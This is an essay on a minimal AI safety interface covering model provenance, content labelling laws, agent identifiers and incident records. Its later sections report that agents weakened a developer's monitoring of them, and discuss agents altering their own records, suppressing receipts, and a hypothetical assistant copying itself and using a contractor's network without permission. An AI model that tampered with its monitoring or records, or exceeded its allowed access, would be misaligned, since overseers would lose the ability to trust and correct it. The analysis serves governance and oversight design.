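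Less popular models have even less documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million Hugging Face models and found that 7.1% listed a training dataset and 29.6% listed a base model. The second figure is hard to interpret because a blank field may mean either that the model was built from scratch or that the developer did not name its base model.

A model card may also contain little information. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), 67% of about two million models had a card, and half of these cards were shorter than about 240 words. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that nearly 68% of the models it studied came with no information about their training data.

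#### Why one software library has signatures

Signing was rarer still before OMS existed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared Hugging Face with three registries for other software. Developers on Hugging Face could sign each set of changes to a model, but in 2023 they signed about 0.1% of these sets, and only 24% of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures, 97.1% of files were signed.

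Maven Central requires signatures, but only 73% of them were valid, and most of the others failed because keys had expired or gone missing. Docker Hub, where a dedicated tool handles the signing, had signatures on only 1% of its files, but all of them were valid. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no effect from well-known cyberattacks or new government recommendations. Their comparison covers only four registries with different users, but it fits the pattern of earlier mandates, in which companies did what a checkpoint tested. A model host that refuses unsigned uploads could be such a checkpoint if it also verifies the signatures and supplies a tool that makes signing easy.

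### Testing parentage from behaviour

If ClinicSoft denies using Northlake's model, an investigator may be able to test the denial. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so the new model still tends to answer like its parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that gives the same prompts to a suspect model and its alleged parent and compares their next words. The test checks whether the suspect agrees with the alleged parent more than unrelated models do. An investigator can run it without access to the suspect model's weights.

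In trials on more than 600 models, 5–10% of the links the test reported were false, and it missed 10–20% of the real ones. The models had at most four billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems.

False links matter more when few of the tested models are related. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 models for descendants of a faulty one, and only 20 are descendants. A test that detects 85% of descendants finds 17 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 980, it adds about 20 unrelated models, so more than half of the flagged models are unrelated to the faulty one. The regulator would do better to use such a test to choose which developers to investigate than to decide which ones to punish.

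*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers stronger proof by using the order of the training data. Developers normally shuffle their training examples, and the later ones leave a stronger trace in the finished model. Northlake could test whether ClinicSoft's model predicts Northlake's later training examples better than the earlier ones. Northlake's random order could not have affected an independently trained model, so Northlake can calculate how likely the observed pattern would be by chance. In the paper's tests, this probability was about one in 100 million or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models.

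That is far more convincing than a resemblance, but the test requires Northlake's training data in its exact order, so a regulator would need Northlake's help to run it. A mandate could require developers to keep a record of the order, which is small compared with the data.

Someone who expects a test may also try to defeat it. *Stemma* (2026) builds a fingerprint from the original model's predictions and looks for it in the suspect model's answers. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to detect the test or alter its response. That assumption is reasonable if a developer forgot to name a parent model, but much less so if the developer is hiding it.

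### A model that shares no weights with its source

ClinicSoft could instead have sent a million letters to Northlake's model through an online service, saved the summaries and trained a new, smaller model to produce similar ones. This is called distillation. The new model can start from random weights, so none of its files come from Northlake's and no calculation on Northlake's weights will reproduce them.

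The hospital still has reason to care, because if Northlake's model often leaves allergies out of its summaries, a model trained on those summaries may learn to do the same. A warning about Northlake's model should reach ClinicSoft's customers, but no hash or signature links ClinicSoft's model to Northlake's.

Tests of behaviour are of limited help. *Model Provenance Testing* looks for models derived by "lighter customization such as fine-tuning". A distilled model may well answer like its source, but a resemblance can also arise innocently if two companies distilled the same third model or trained on web pages full of a popular chatbot's answers. The training-order test looks for any statistical dependence on Northlake's training. A distilled model has this dependence in principle, but summaries of medical letters are unlikely to carry much trace of the order in which Northlake's model saw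 its data.

Better evidence is likely to come from outside the model. Northlake's records may show that one customer requested a million summaries, although ClinicSoft could have spread the requests over many accounts. ClinicSoft's training data would settle the matter if investigators could obtain it and be sure it was complete. Erfan and colleagues describe tools that help by signing a bill of materials during training, including a hash of each dataset. Others use secure hardware to attest to the training process. These tools can show that a particular dataset went into a particular model, so a developer cannot later claim to have used a cleaner one, but they cannot show who wrote the text in the dataset.

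Lawmakers therefore have to rely on a statement from the developer. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for the summary includes a section on data generated by other AI models. Customers can use this information if it is honest, and a false statement gives the authorities grounds for enforcement.

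### Evidence from labels on outputs

For images, video and audio, the leading provenance format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a system creates an image, its software writes a record called a manifest, which can name the system and list what it did. The software includes a hash of the image in the manifest, signs the manifest, and usually embeds it in the file. A program that later edits the image can add its own manifest, which refers to the earlier one.

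The signature shows whether anyone has altered the image or the manifest. But as TechInformed explains, it does not stop anyone from removing the manifest. Taking a screenshot, for example, creates a new file without the manifest. C2PA addresses this by combining the manifest with an invisible watermark, or with a fingerprint calculated from the image's appearance, so that software can find a stored copy of a missing manifest. A model has no equally simple counterpart to a screenshot, but someone who uploads a copy to another site can leave out its signature file.

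#### What platforms do with the labels

The publication Indicator tested five social media platforms in October 2025 by uploading 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator's second audit, reported in March 2026, found that LinkedIn and Pinterest had labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. These audits measured what users could see, not whether the metadata survived. A platform may keep a manifest without showing a label, or use the manifest to label a post and then delete the manifest.

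Some failures began with the company whose tool generated the image. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its image generator did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata. It used a tag from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram sometimes recognised this tag, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Having two formats was enough to leave some images unlabelled, even though these companies had all promised to label AI content. Model metadata could fail in the same way if each host reads a different bill-of-materials format.

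### Three labelling mandates

China, the European Union and California now all require companies to mark AI-generated content, and their rules differ in how much information the mark must carry.

| Rule | Dates | Information required in the file | Duties of platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | Since 1 September 2025 | That the content is AI-generated; the provider's name or code; a content number | Check the metadata and label content as confirmed, possible or suspected AI output |
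| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Since 2 August 2026 for new systems; since 2 December 2026 for those already on the market | A machine-readable mark that the content is AI-generated or manipulated | None specific to platforms in Article 50 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Since 2 August 2026, with amendments since 30 September 2026 | Provider; system and version; time and date; unique identifier; whether the system created or altered the content | From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect and show provenance data and must not knowingly strip it |

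China's rules are the most specific about format. A national standard names the metadata fields, with separate fields for the company that produced the content and the platform that distributed it. Most content also needs a label that people can see or hear. The EU rule doesn't prescribe fields, but it requires marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for unmarked output at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

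A voluntary code of practice supplements the EU rule. Its chairs said the code's marking rules are aligned with California's, in a statement published in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The alignment is only partial, because California's duties apply only to images, video and audio, while the EU's and China's also cover text, which loses its metadata as soon as someone copies and pastes it. Uuk (2026) noted in August, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its Claude models under the EU rules.

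California has already amended its law to remove a threshold that had exempted systems with fewer than a million monthly users (amended text published by CalMatters, 2026). The law no longer requires companies to offer users a visible label, but it still requires a hidden one (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The hidden label must follow widely recognised industry standards, but the law does not name C2PA or any other format. Companies can therefore switch to a better format without new legislation, but they can also make incompatible choices like Meta's.

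Compliance was poor when the California and EU duties began. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked thirteen large generative AI providers and found no public tool for checking content at seven of them. Only one of the available tools recognised every image made by its own company's generator. All 82 companies that signed the marking section of the EU code had agreed to build a public checking tool. These results come from the first weeks of the new rules, so they show that many companies were late, but not that the mandates have failed.

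#### When someone else modifies the system

California's law also applies to licensees of AI systems. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the hidden mark, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But providers don't have to monitor licensees, and a provider that publishes its weights for anyone to download may not know who its licensees are.

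From 1 January 2027, *AB 853* (CalMatters, 2025) bars model hosts from knowingly offering a generative system that fails to place the required marks. The word "knowingly" limits the rule, and so does the design of many downloadable systems. If separate software adds the mark after the model has produced an image, a user can delete that software and keep the model. The host can check the system it offers, but it can't check what users do with the system after downloading it.

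### A minimal record for models

California requires five facts about each image, and a model record could be shorter. It would need to let people check that a copy is the one its publisher released, contact the publisher, and find models derived from a faulty one, and three fields under one signature would be enough for that.

| Field | What others can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
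| Hash of every file | Whether a copy matches the signed original | That an online service really runs these files |
| Publisher's verified name | Whether the holder of the publisher's key signed the record | That the publisher did the work it describes |
| Source models, identified by hash, and how each contributed | Quantisation and simple merging, given the exact recipe; fine-tuning, with some errors | Distillation, and the absence of unlisted sources |

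The hash also serves as an exact version number, so the record needs no separate version field. Licences, safety tests and summaries of training data can go in other documents that cite the hash, just as security databases cite a CVE number. The uses listed here don't require a recipe for repeating the quantisation, so it is optional. Lawmakers who want outsiders to verify quantised files, which many people run, would have to require publishers to include the recipe and release their calibration data.

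Outsiders cannot calculate any of the hashes for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Liu and Tsai mention secure hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, which could support the developer's claim. Even without such a statement, an inspector with access to the servers can later use the hash to check whether the developer used the declared files. A hash can also identify an unreleased source model without revealing anything else about it.

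Requiring a verified name would exclude volunteers who want to stay anonymous, including some who make quantised files that others depend on. A law could instead let them sign with a cryptographic key that isn't tied to a name, and leave hospitals and other cautious buyers to insist on a name. People could still find the models derived from a faulty one, since that depends on each model's list of sources.

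A developer that used no earlier model should have to write "none" in the list of sources rather than leave it blank. This would remove the ambiguity in Hugging Face's base-model field, and a developer hiding its sources would have to make a false statement instead of just omitting them. The rule also needs a limit, because almost any model trained on recent web pages has learned from some AI-generated text. It could reasonably require developers to list only the models whose outputs they deliberately generated or acquired for training.

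If ClinicSoft writes "none" after training on a million of Northlake's summaries, its record will pass every automatic check, and a warning about Northlake's model will not reach the hospital. If the truth comes out through Northlake's logs or a former employee, the signature will at least prevent ClinicSoft from denying that it wrote "none".

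## Where does the comparison with IP and POSIX break down?

Six differences weaken the comparison between a safety interface and IP or POSIX, which matters because much of the case for a thin layer rests on the success of those two standards. One difference is how soon a false entry harms whoever made it. A computer that puts the wrong destination on an IP packet gets no reply, whereas ClinicSoft loses nothing by writing a false "none" until somebody discovers the truth.

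### What the analogy assumes

By fixing a few rules and leaving the rest alone, IP connected very different networks, and POSIX gave programmers one way to write for very different computers. AI developers also build very different systems, and regulators, insurers and investigators want information about them for different purposes. The argument is that a few fixed rules should therefore be able to connect these groups too.

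The conclusion follows only if a safety interface would work under similar conditions, which takes six premises:

1. Incentives: whoever joins the layer gains by joining.
2. Bypass: nobody can get around it.
3. Truth: false information soon causes a visible failure.
4. Meaning: everyone understands the fields in the same way.
5. Neutrality: the layer serves everyone alike.
6. Tampering: an AI system cannot alter the information about itself.

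None of these holds completely for AI, so the comparison is useful only as far as other arrangements can make up for what is missing.

### Who gains by joining

Bucknall and colleagues say that the benefit of adopting a protocol such as IP is proportional to the number of existing adopters. Suppose connecting a network costs $500, and each network it can then reach is worth $1 to its owner. The owner would lose $400 by joining when there are 100 other networks, but would gain $500 when there are 1,000.

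Incident reporting never reaches such a turning point. Suppose filing a report costs a developer $50,000 in legal risk and lost business, and helps nine rivals avoid losses of $20,000 each. The industry gains $130,000 overall, but the developer that files loses $50,000, and would lose just as much if it had ninety rivals. If the reports are open to everyone, the developer can also learn from its rivals' reports without filing its own.

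This contrast slightly overstates the internet's advantage, because the original IP had unusually favorable incentives for adoption, even among internet protocols. IPv6, the intended successor to the version of IP that most networks used, has been a standard since 1998 but still serves only about half of internet users. Bucknall and colleagues attribute its slow adoption to the costs that early adopters faced because the two versions are incompatible.

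Customers and investors could supply the missing reward. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the AI policy researcher Brundage lists groups that might demand compliance with safety standards, including government and company buyers, insurers, and investors making large loans. Brundage also wants fines for companies that break the standards, combined with encouragement to report mistakes honestly. Such rewards would need careful design. An insurance discount for developers with few recorded incidents would encourage them to hide some, so the insurer would have to reward good record-keeping instead.

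Agent identifiers are easier to reward, because a business can ask for one before it deals with an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, argues that every organisation that admits only registered agents puts pressure on its counterparties to register theirs. Identifiers could then spread somewhat as IP did. They would also let an agent build a reputation, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this depends on a persistent identity, since an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new one. A persistent identity conflicts with using a separate label at each service to protect privacy, unless the issuer passes on the agent's record with each new label.

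Market demand has limits even for identifiers. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect strong demand for agents that a public registry ties to identifiable owners, because anyone who lends money or pays in advance wants somebody to sue. But they give four reasons why this demand will not be enough:

- A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had a chance to choose whom to deal with.
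- An agent may present false credentials.
- Both sides may prefer secrecy, as a money launderer and a crooked buyer would.
- A business may avoid checking because checks cost money and it cannot easily be blamed for what it did not know.

The reluctance to check is the most awkward of these problems for a voluntary scheme, because it affects honest businesses. If only one agent in ten has an identifier, a shop that requires one turns away nine in ten of its automated customers. A legal duty to check would remove the advantage of competitors that accept agents without identifiers. It would not help with incident records, because a buyer cannot check them for gaps.

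### An agent without a label still works

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on its user's behalf. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser window to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string, a short text that identifies software to a website, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

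A computer that refuses to use IP cannot exchange data with the rest of the internet, and Beck defines the waist as the sole means of reaching what lies below it. By that definition a safety interface is not a waist, because an agent's purchases travel over the internet and the payment networks, and its identifier is only sent along with them. Programmers do bypass POSIX, for example to use graphics hardware, but their programs are then harder to move to another system. A developer that leaves out an identifier loses nothing unless somebody checks for it.

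Many developers do not give websites a reliable way to identify their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as it stood at the end of 2025. Only seven had published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. One developer advertised that its agent browsed "like a human". Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from. The Index did not test the agents, so some may identify themselves in undocumented ways.

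#### What the courts have allowed

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A district court banned Perplexity's Comet assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban in August. It reasoned that the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool, because the requests to Amazon came from the user's browser and never from Perplexity's servers. In September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

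Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the ruling assesses only Amazon's likelihood of success, and that a company whose servers contacted the website directly might still be liable. But the ruling shows that a law against hacking does not necessarily require an agent to identify itself, even when a website has told the agent's maker to keep out.

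Websites can also rely on their contracts, which the court left Amazon free to enforce. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won under the anti-hacking law in the same appeals court, but the trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Contracts can therefore be effective, but the website must first notice that its visitor is an agent.

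#### Where a checkpoint could stand

Agents depend on money, accounts and computing power, and the companies that supply these could refuse to serve agents without identifiers. Arbel and colleagues propose requiring agents to present credentials in economically significant transactions and businesses to check them. A business that did not check might share liability for harm the agent caused, and unregistered agents would lose access to legitimate finance. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

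Some of these checkpoints are easier to evade than others. Banks and websites can still mistake an agent for the customer whose card or password it uses. A cloud company is harder to evade because it knows who pays for its computers, although it may not know whether they are running an agent. Arbel and colleagues expect companies that sell computing power to prefer registered agents, because those companies can enforce contracts with them.

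The Grid's certificates were an effective checkpoint because nobody could use its shared research computers without one. Beck argues that dropping the certificate requirement would have allowed more supports, though how the requirement affected the Grid's spread is debatable. Lawmakers face the same trade-off. They could close the bypass by requiring every website to verify every visitor, but people would then have to prove their identity to expose a few agents. A duty that applies only to large payments would leave more gaps but burden everyone else much less.

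### The evil bit

On 1 April 2003, Bellovin, who had explained in 1989 how attackers could fake the source address of an IP packet, published an April Fools' joke in the form of an internet specification. *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003), also known as RFC 3514, proposes a defence that uses the one unused bit in the header. Harmless packets would set it to 0 and packets with evil intent would set it to 1. Attack programs "MUST" set the bit correctly, and firewalls must discard every packet with the bit set to 1 and let all others through. The document warns that security mechanisms "depend critically on the evil bit being set properly".

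The joke works because the format is sound. The field has two possible values and both are valid, so no conformance test can reject either, and an attacker can write 0. In 2015 the network engineer Ben Cartwright-Cox found that 436 of some 20,000 popular websites dropped requests with the bit set, which protects them only from attackers who choose to set it.

IP can catch some errors by itself. Software discards a packet with a damaged header, and a packet with the wrong destination goes to the wrong place, so a sender who wants the packet to arrive has a good reason to give the right destination. The sender has no such reason to give its true source address unless it needs a reply, and attackers fake this field. Most of what a safety interface would carry is like the source address, because a false entry mainly harms someone other than its author.

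The comparison with the evil bit doesn't quite fit incident records. An anonymous attacker risks almost nothing by setting the bit to 0, but a company that files a false report has employees who know the truth and assets that a court can seize. Also, most AI failures are accidents, which a developer with nothing to hide may report accurately. The comparison better fits a rule requiring fraudsters to label their own agents.

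#### What attestation and audits add

An attestation is stronger when it comes from someone with no reason to lie, unlike the telephone companies that vouched for false numbers. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service an agent deals with sign a receipt for what the agent did. If Maya's agent bought a $1,300 seat, the airline would sign for $1,300, and TripCo could not later claim that the price was $500. But *Notarized Agents* says that services have no inherent incentive to issue receipts, and it puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Receipts therefore need the same kind of reward or legal duty as the records they are meant to check.

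Outside audits can test the records against other evidence. Brundage describes a range of assessments, from testing the product the public can buy to examining training data and internal documents. How much an audit deters depends on how often the developer lies. Suppose an auditor picks 5% of a developer's incident records at random and compares them with the underlying logs. The auditor has about a 64% chance of finding at least one false record if there are 20 (1 − 0.95^20), but only a 5% chance if there is one. The auditor would also have to search the logs for unrecorded incidents, since a sample of filed records cannot include them.

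Audits are thus better at discouraging habitual falsification than at exposing a single concealed accident, which an employee is more likely to reveal. Brundage recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and suggests that bounties, which have worked in finance, could work for AI too. Unless whistleblowers have strong protection, the fact that nobody has come forward is very weak evidence that a developer's records are honest.

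### What counts as harm, or as one agent?

Each router that forwards an IP packet reduces a number in the header by at least one and discards the packet if the number reaches zero, which prevents it from circulating forever. Nobody has to interpret the number. But whether an AI system has caused "serious harm" may depend on who the victim is, how long the effects last and what would have happened anyway.

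Software can at least ensure that both sides start from the same definitions. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes a protocol for nuclear licensing in which one AI agent acts for the applicant and another for the regulator. Each agent publishes a card naming the version of the regulatory vocabulary it supports, and they do not begin substantive communication if their versions are incompatible. This prevents an applicant from relying on a definition that the regulator has since changed, but two agents with the same definition may still classify the same event differently.

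Lawmakers could replace judgement with mechanical triggers, such as any disputed payment above $10,000. A developer could apply this rule automatically, but it would cover many ordinary refunds and would have missed the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, which involved no payment. Letting the readers of a record classify the event avoids this problem, but the developer must still decide whether to record the event at all.

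It can also be unclear what an agent identifier refers to. Arbel and colleagues imagine a homeowner who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells the homeowner that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen, since they started out identical but had separate tasks and memories.

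A shared layer can mostly work without a rule for whether copies count as one agent or many, as long as it labels every instance and records which one started which. Investigators could then count the copies as one agent to find the responsible owner, and as eighteen to find the one that went wrong. The layer would need a fixed rule only if the law imposed duties or penalties on agents themselves, because it would have to be clear which agent was being penalised.

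### A layer that takes sides

IP carries a bank's website and a fraudster's in the same way. Regulators, however, want a safety interface to collect information from agents so that they can stop some of those agents.

The format can remain neutral even if the people who use it do not. A Legal Entity Identifier has the same format whether it belongs to a charity or a company under sanctions, and a bank decides separately whether to trade. An agent identifier could work the same way. But developers will still consider how others are likely to use the information. If every firewall discards packets with the evil bit set, even a sender with harmless but unusual traffic has a reason to leave it unset. Likewise, if a cautious bank refuses all agents from any developer with a recent incident, developers will record fewer incidents.

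Companies may also use the information for reasons that have little to do with safety. Amazon tried to show that Comet's assistant caused irreparable harm partly by claiming that the assistant might not choose the best price or product for a shopper. According to Cooley, the appeals court found this weak and abstract, and was not persuaded by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns either. MediaPost quotes Judge Milan Smith as writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The Knight First Amendment Institute and two civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

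If Perplexity had identified its assistant, Amazon could have blocked it without going to court. A mandatory identifier would let every large platform block agents this way, whether they were dangerous or merely bad for its business. Lawmakers could forbid large platforms to refuse an agent except on grounds of safety or fraud. But that rule would regulate how platforms behave, which goes well beyond a thin interface, and someone would have to decide whether each refusal was really about safety or fraud. Without such a rule, some developers would have a legitimate reason to resist identifiers.

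### When agents can alter their own records

AI agents can sometimes operate the software that records what they do, whereas a packet cannot rewrite the log of the router that forwards it. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. A developer could therefore sign a false record in good faith, and penalties for lying would not prevent this.

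System administrators have dealt with a milder version of the problem for decades. On a POSIX system, a program with enough privileges can change the machine's logs, so administrators often send copies to a separate machine. Developers can likewise keep an agent's records where the agent has no permission to change them. This works only if the agent does not control the software that sends the records.

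Receipts from other companies are harder for an agent to alter, but an agent that never contacts a participating service generates none, and an investigator may not notice that anything is missing. *Notarized Agents* calls this a suppression attack. It outlines a possible remedy but does not specify it. The remedy is a mandatory "heartbeat", a regular signal whose absence would show that something was missing. Even this signal would show only that an agent was running, not what it did between signals.

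An investigator should also be wary of asking agents what happened. In the story of the slow connection, the homeowner asks the assistant to investigate, and it relays explanations from other agents that took part. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits responsibility for the agent that authorised the illegal route. Records from the defence contractor and the internet provider would be better evidence than these accounts.

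### How much each candidate suffers

The differences do not affect identifiers, incident records and provenance metadata equally. The order below reflects a judgement of how much each difference weakens the comparison, given the available remedies.

| Candidate | Differences, most damaging first | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Bypass, neutrality, incentives, truth, meaning, tampering | An agent without a label can pass for its user, and a label may get it blocked. Keys expose most copied labels, and operators can protect the keys from the agent. |
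| Incident record | Incentives, truth, tampering, meaning, neutrality, bypass | A candid report hurts the developer, and outsiders rarely notice a missing or false one. Investigators can also seek evidence without using the layer. |
| Provenance metadata | Truth, incentives, bypass, meaning, neutrality, tampering | A developer can conceal distillation. Model hosts can demand a record, but users can download models elsewhere. A stored model file cannot edit its record. |

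The order could change if banks had to verify every agent that makes a large payment. Bypass would then do less harm to identifiers, and the power to exclude rivals' agents might become the greater concern. Incident records would improve most if victims and services could file their own.

### Information without limits

Even if lawmakers solved all these problems, and every agent had a genuine label, every failure had an accurate record and every model had a complete history, a developer that disclosed the required information could still release a dangerous system. Whether the layer would improve safety depends on what people do with the information, and there are two very different expectations about that.

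#### Information as a precondition

Arbel and colleagues write, "Law cannot govern what it cannot see." They argue that liability, taxes, licences and shutdown orders all fail if nobody can tell which AI system acted. They take their precedents from the history of states, which began naming and counting people in order to tax and conscript them. Spanish administrators in the Philippines, for example, handed out catalogues of approved surnames so that any clerk could identify a person. The example supports the claim that rules need records, but a government can later use the same records to enforce whatever rules it chooses.

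Arbel and colleagues do not think identification is enough. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI system's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out lasting agents with stable goals. They want thick identity because owners cannot watch everything their agents do, and the law may need to influence the agents directly. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and every action in its name would need a digital certificate. Arbel and colleagues argue that the agents in charge would have a reason to obey the law, because a fine would take away money and computing power they need for their goals.

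The prediction about how such agents would behave is speculative, and the proposal goes far beyond a thin interface. An identifier linked to an accountable party would provide the thin identity without requiring anyone to accept the rest.

The claim that information must come first is convincing for limits on conduct, but less so for limits on capability. A regulator cannot fine the owner of an agent that made illegal payments without knowing who the owner is. But a government could require an outside test before a model goes on sale, or restrict the computing power available for training, without labelling any agents. To enforce these limits, it would need other information, such as test results or the location of advanced chips, but not the three kinds that a safety interface would carry.

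#### Information as paperwork

The opposite worry is that companies and lawmakers will treat the records as a substitute for safety. Staufer and colleagues found signs of what they call a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which developers publish general safety frameworks but selectively disclose the evidence needed to assess the risks. Half of the 30 agents in their index had such a framework, and only five lacked any documented compliance with general business standards, such as those for data security. Yet the developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and there was no information about outside testing for 23.

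One of their case studies is Breeze, a set of agent-building tools for companies from the software firm HubSpot. Breeze holds several compliance certificates, and an outside security company tested its defences against intruders. But HubSpot published neither the test's method nor its results, so customers could learn only that the test had taken place.

A safety interface could encourage more of this. A developer might present valid identifiers and tidy incident records as proof that its agents are safe, and legislators might think they had dealt with the problem. The index can't show that this would happen, because it covers largely voluntary disclosures. Staufer and colleagues criticize empty disclosure, but they also conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary.

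#### Connecting records to limits

Brundage's account of what AI governance needs helps explain why both views have some force. The needs are standards that define what is safe enough, incentives to meet them, and evidence that companies do. A safety interface supplies some of the evidence, and a mandate adds an incentive to provide it, but neither defines how safe an agent has to be. Without that standard, a regulator that learns of a hundred misdirected payments has no agreed basis for deciding whether that is too many.

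Car regulators had such a standard before they required a diagnostic port, because the law already limited exhaust emissions. AI lawmakers could similarly decide in advance what the records will trigger. For example, three reports of the same dangerous failure within a month could suspend sales of an agent until an independent laboratory had tested it, and the developer could not lift the suspension by filing more paperwork. But a developer with two reports on file would have a strong reason not to submit a third, so the count should include reports from victims, banks and other services.

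## Who would control the layer, and how could it change?

Lawmakers will probably get some of the layer's fields wrong, and even the correct ones may need to change as AI systems do. Somebody must therefore be able to revise the layer after thousands of companies have built software around it. Whoever has that power can also use the layer to favour some developers, shut out others or monitor them all.

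### Why half of internet users still lack IPv6

A standard ossifies when so much depends on its present form that people can hardly change it. IP is the best-known case. IPv4, the version that most networks adopted, has 32-bit addresses, which allow about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than there are people. Its successor, IPv6, dates from 1998 and has 128-bit addresses, but only about half of internet users have it.

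A computer that has only IPv4 cannot exchange packets with one that has only IPv6 unless something between them translates. A shop that moved its website entirely to IPv6 would lose the half of its customers who don't have IPv6. If it ran both versions, it would keep every customer, but it would still need an IPv4 address and would have two systems to maintain. It would save nothing until nearly everyone else had moved. Network operators also eased the shortage of IPv4 addresses by letting many devices share one, which made IPv6 less urgent.

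An AI safety layer could ossify in the same way if it had a mistake in a field that both sides must understand. If the law fixed agent labels at a length that proved too short, banks with old software could not read longer ones, so developers would have to keep issuing short ones. A mistake in a field that old software can skip would be much easier to correct. This is a reason to keep the compulsory core small, regardless of how its size affects who can comply at the start.

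### Leaving room for change

A version number identifies the rules a message follows. Every IP packet begins with one, so network equipment should have been able to tell IPv4 and IPv6 apart. But some Ethernet devices processed anything marked as IP as if it had IPv4's layout, so engineers had to give IPv6 a separate marker in the Ethernet wrapper. The fault had done no harm until then because almost every packet had carried the number 4.

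Even a working version number does not make two versions compatible. The Agentic AI Foundation's September 2026 guide, *A2A v1.0*, covers a new version of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which AI agents work together. Among other changes, the new version renames the task status "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". A company that upgrades its programs one at a time will have both old and new senders and readers. If each reader can read only its own version, two of the four sender-reader combinations fail. New readers therefore have to accept both versions for a while, preferably until a fixed date.

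Optional extension fields avoid this problem when old software can safely ignore them. A server that hosted several encrypted websites at one address originally had to present a certificate before receiving the name of the requested site. In 2003 the IETF added an optional field in which the browser sends that name. Older servers ignored the field, so browsers could send it before every server supported it.

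Ignoring a field is dangerous if it contains a restriction. If a later version of an agent identifier added "not valid for payments", a bank with old software would skip the new field and make the payment. Issuers of website certificates can prevent this problem by marking an extension as critical, because software that does not recognise a critical extension must reject the certificate. A safety interface would need a similar mark, but it would have to be used sparingly because each critical field breaks compatibility with older software.

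#### GREASE and RFC 9170

Programs often reject an unfamiliar value because their developers never tested one. *RFC 8701* (2020), by David Benjamin of Google, describes a remedy called GREASE, for "Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility". It reserves some meaningless values, and a browser inserts a few of them at random when it opens an encrypted connection. A correctly written server ignores them. A faulty one breaks the connection, so its maker finds the fault while the software is new, before a real extension arrives. Issuers of agent identifiers could likewise add a meaningless field to some credentials from the first day. If a bank's software rejected those credentials, its customers would soon report the problem.

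*RFC 9170* (2021), written by Martin Thomson and Tommy Pauly for the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's senior technical body, concludes more generally that an extension mechanism stays usable only if people keep using it. It favors real extensions over dummy values like those in GREASE, which show that software tolerates something new but not that it can act on it. It also advises having few places for extensions and using all of them. For example, the field in which a browser names a website has room for other kinds of name besides domain names, but nobody put one into use. So much software now expects a domain name there that another kind would probably fail.

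A blank field that lawmakers reserve "for future use" may therefore not work when they need it. A small scheduled revision each year, such as adding a new category of incident, would be better preparation for a large revision. It would also cost developers some money every year, even when no important change was needed.

### When options stop being shared

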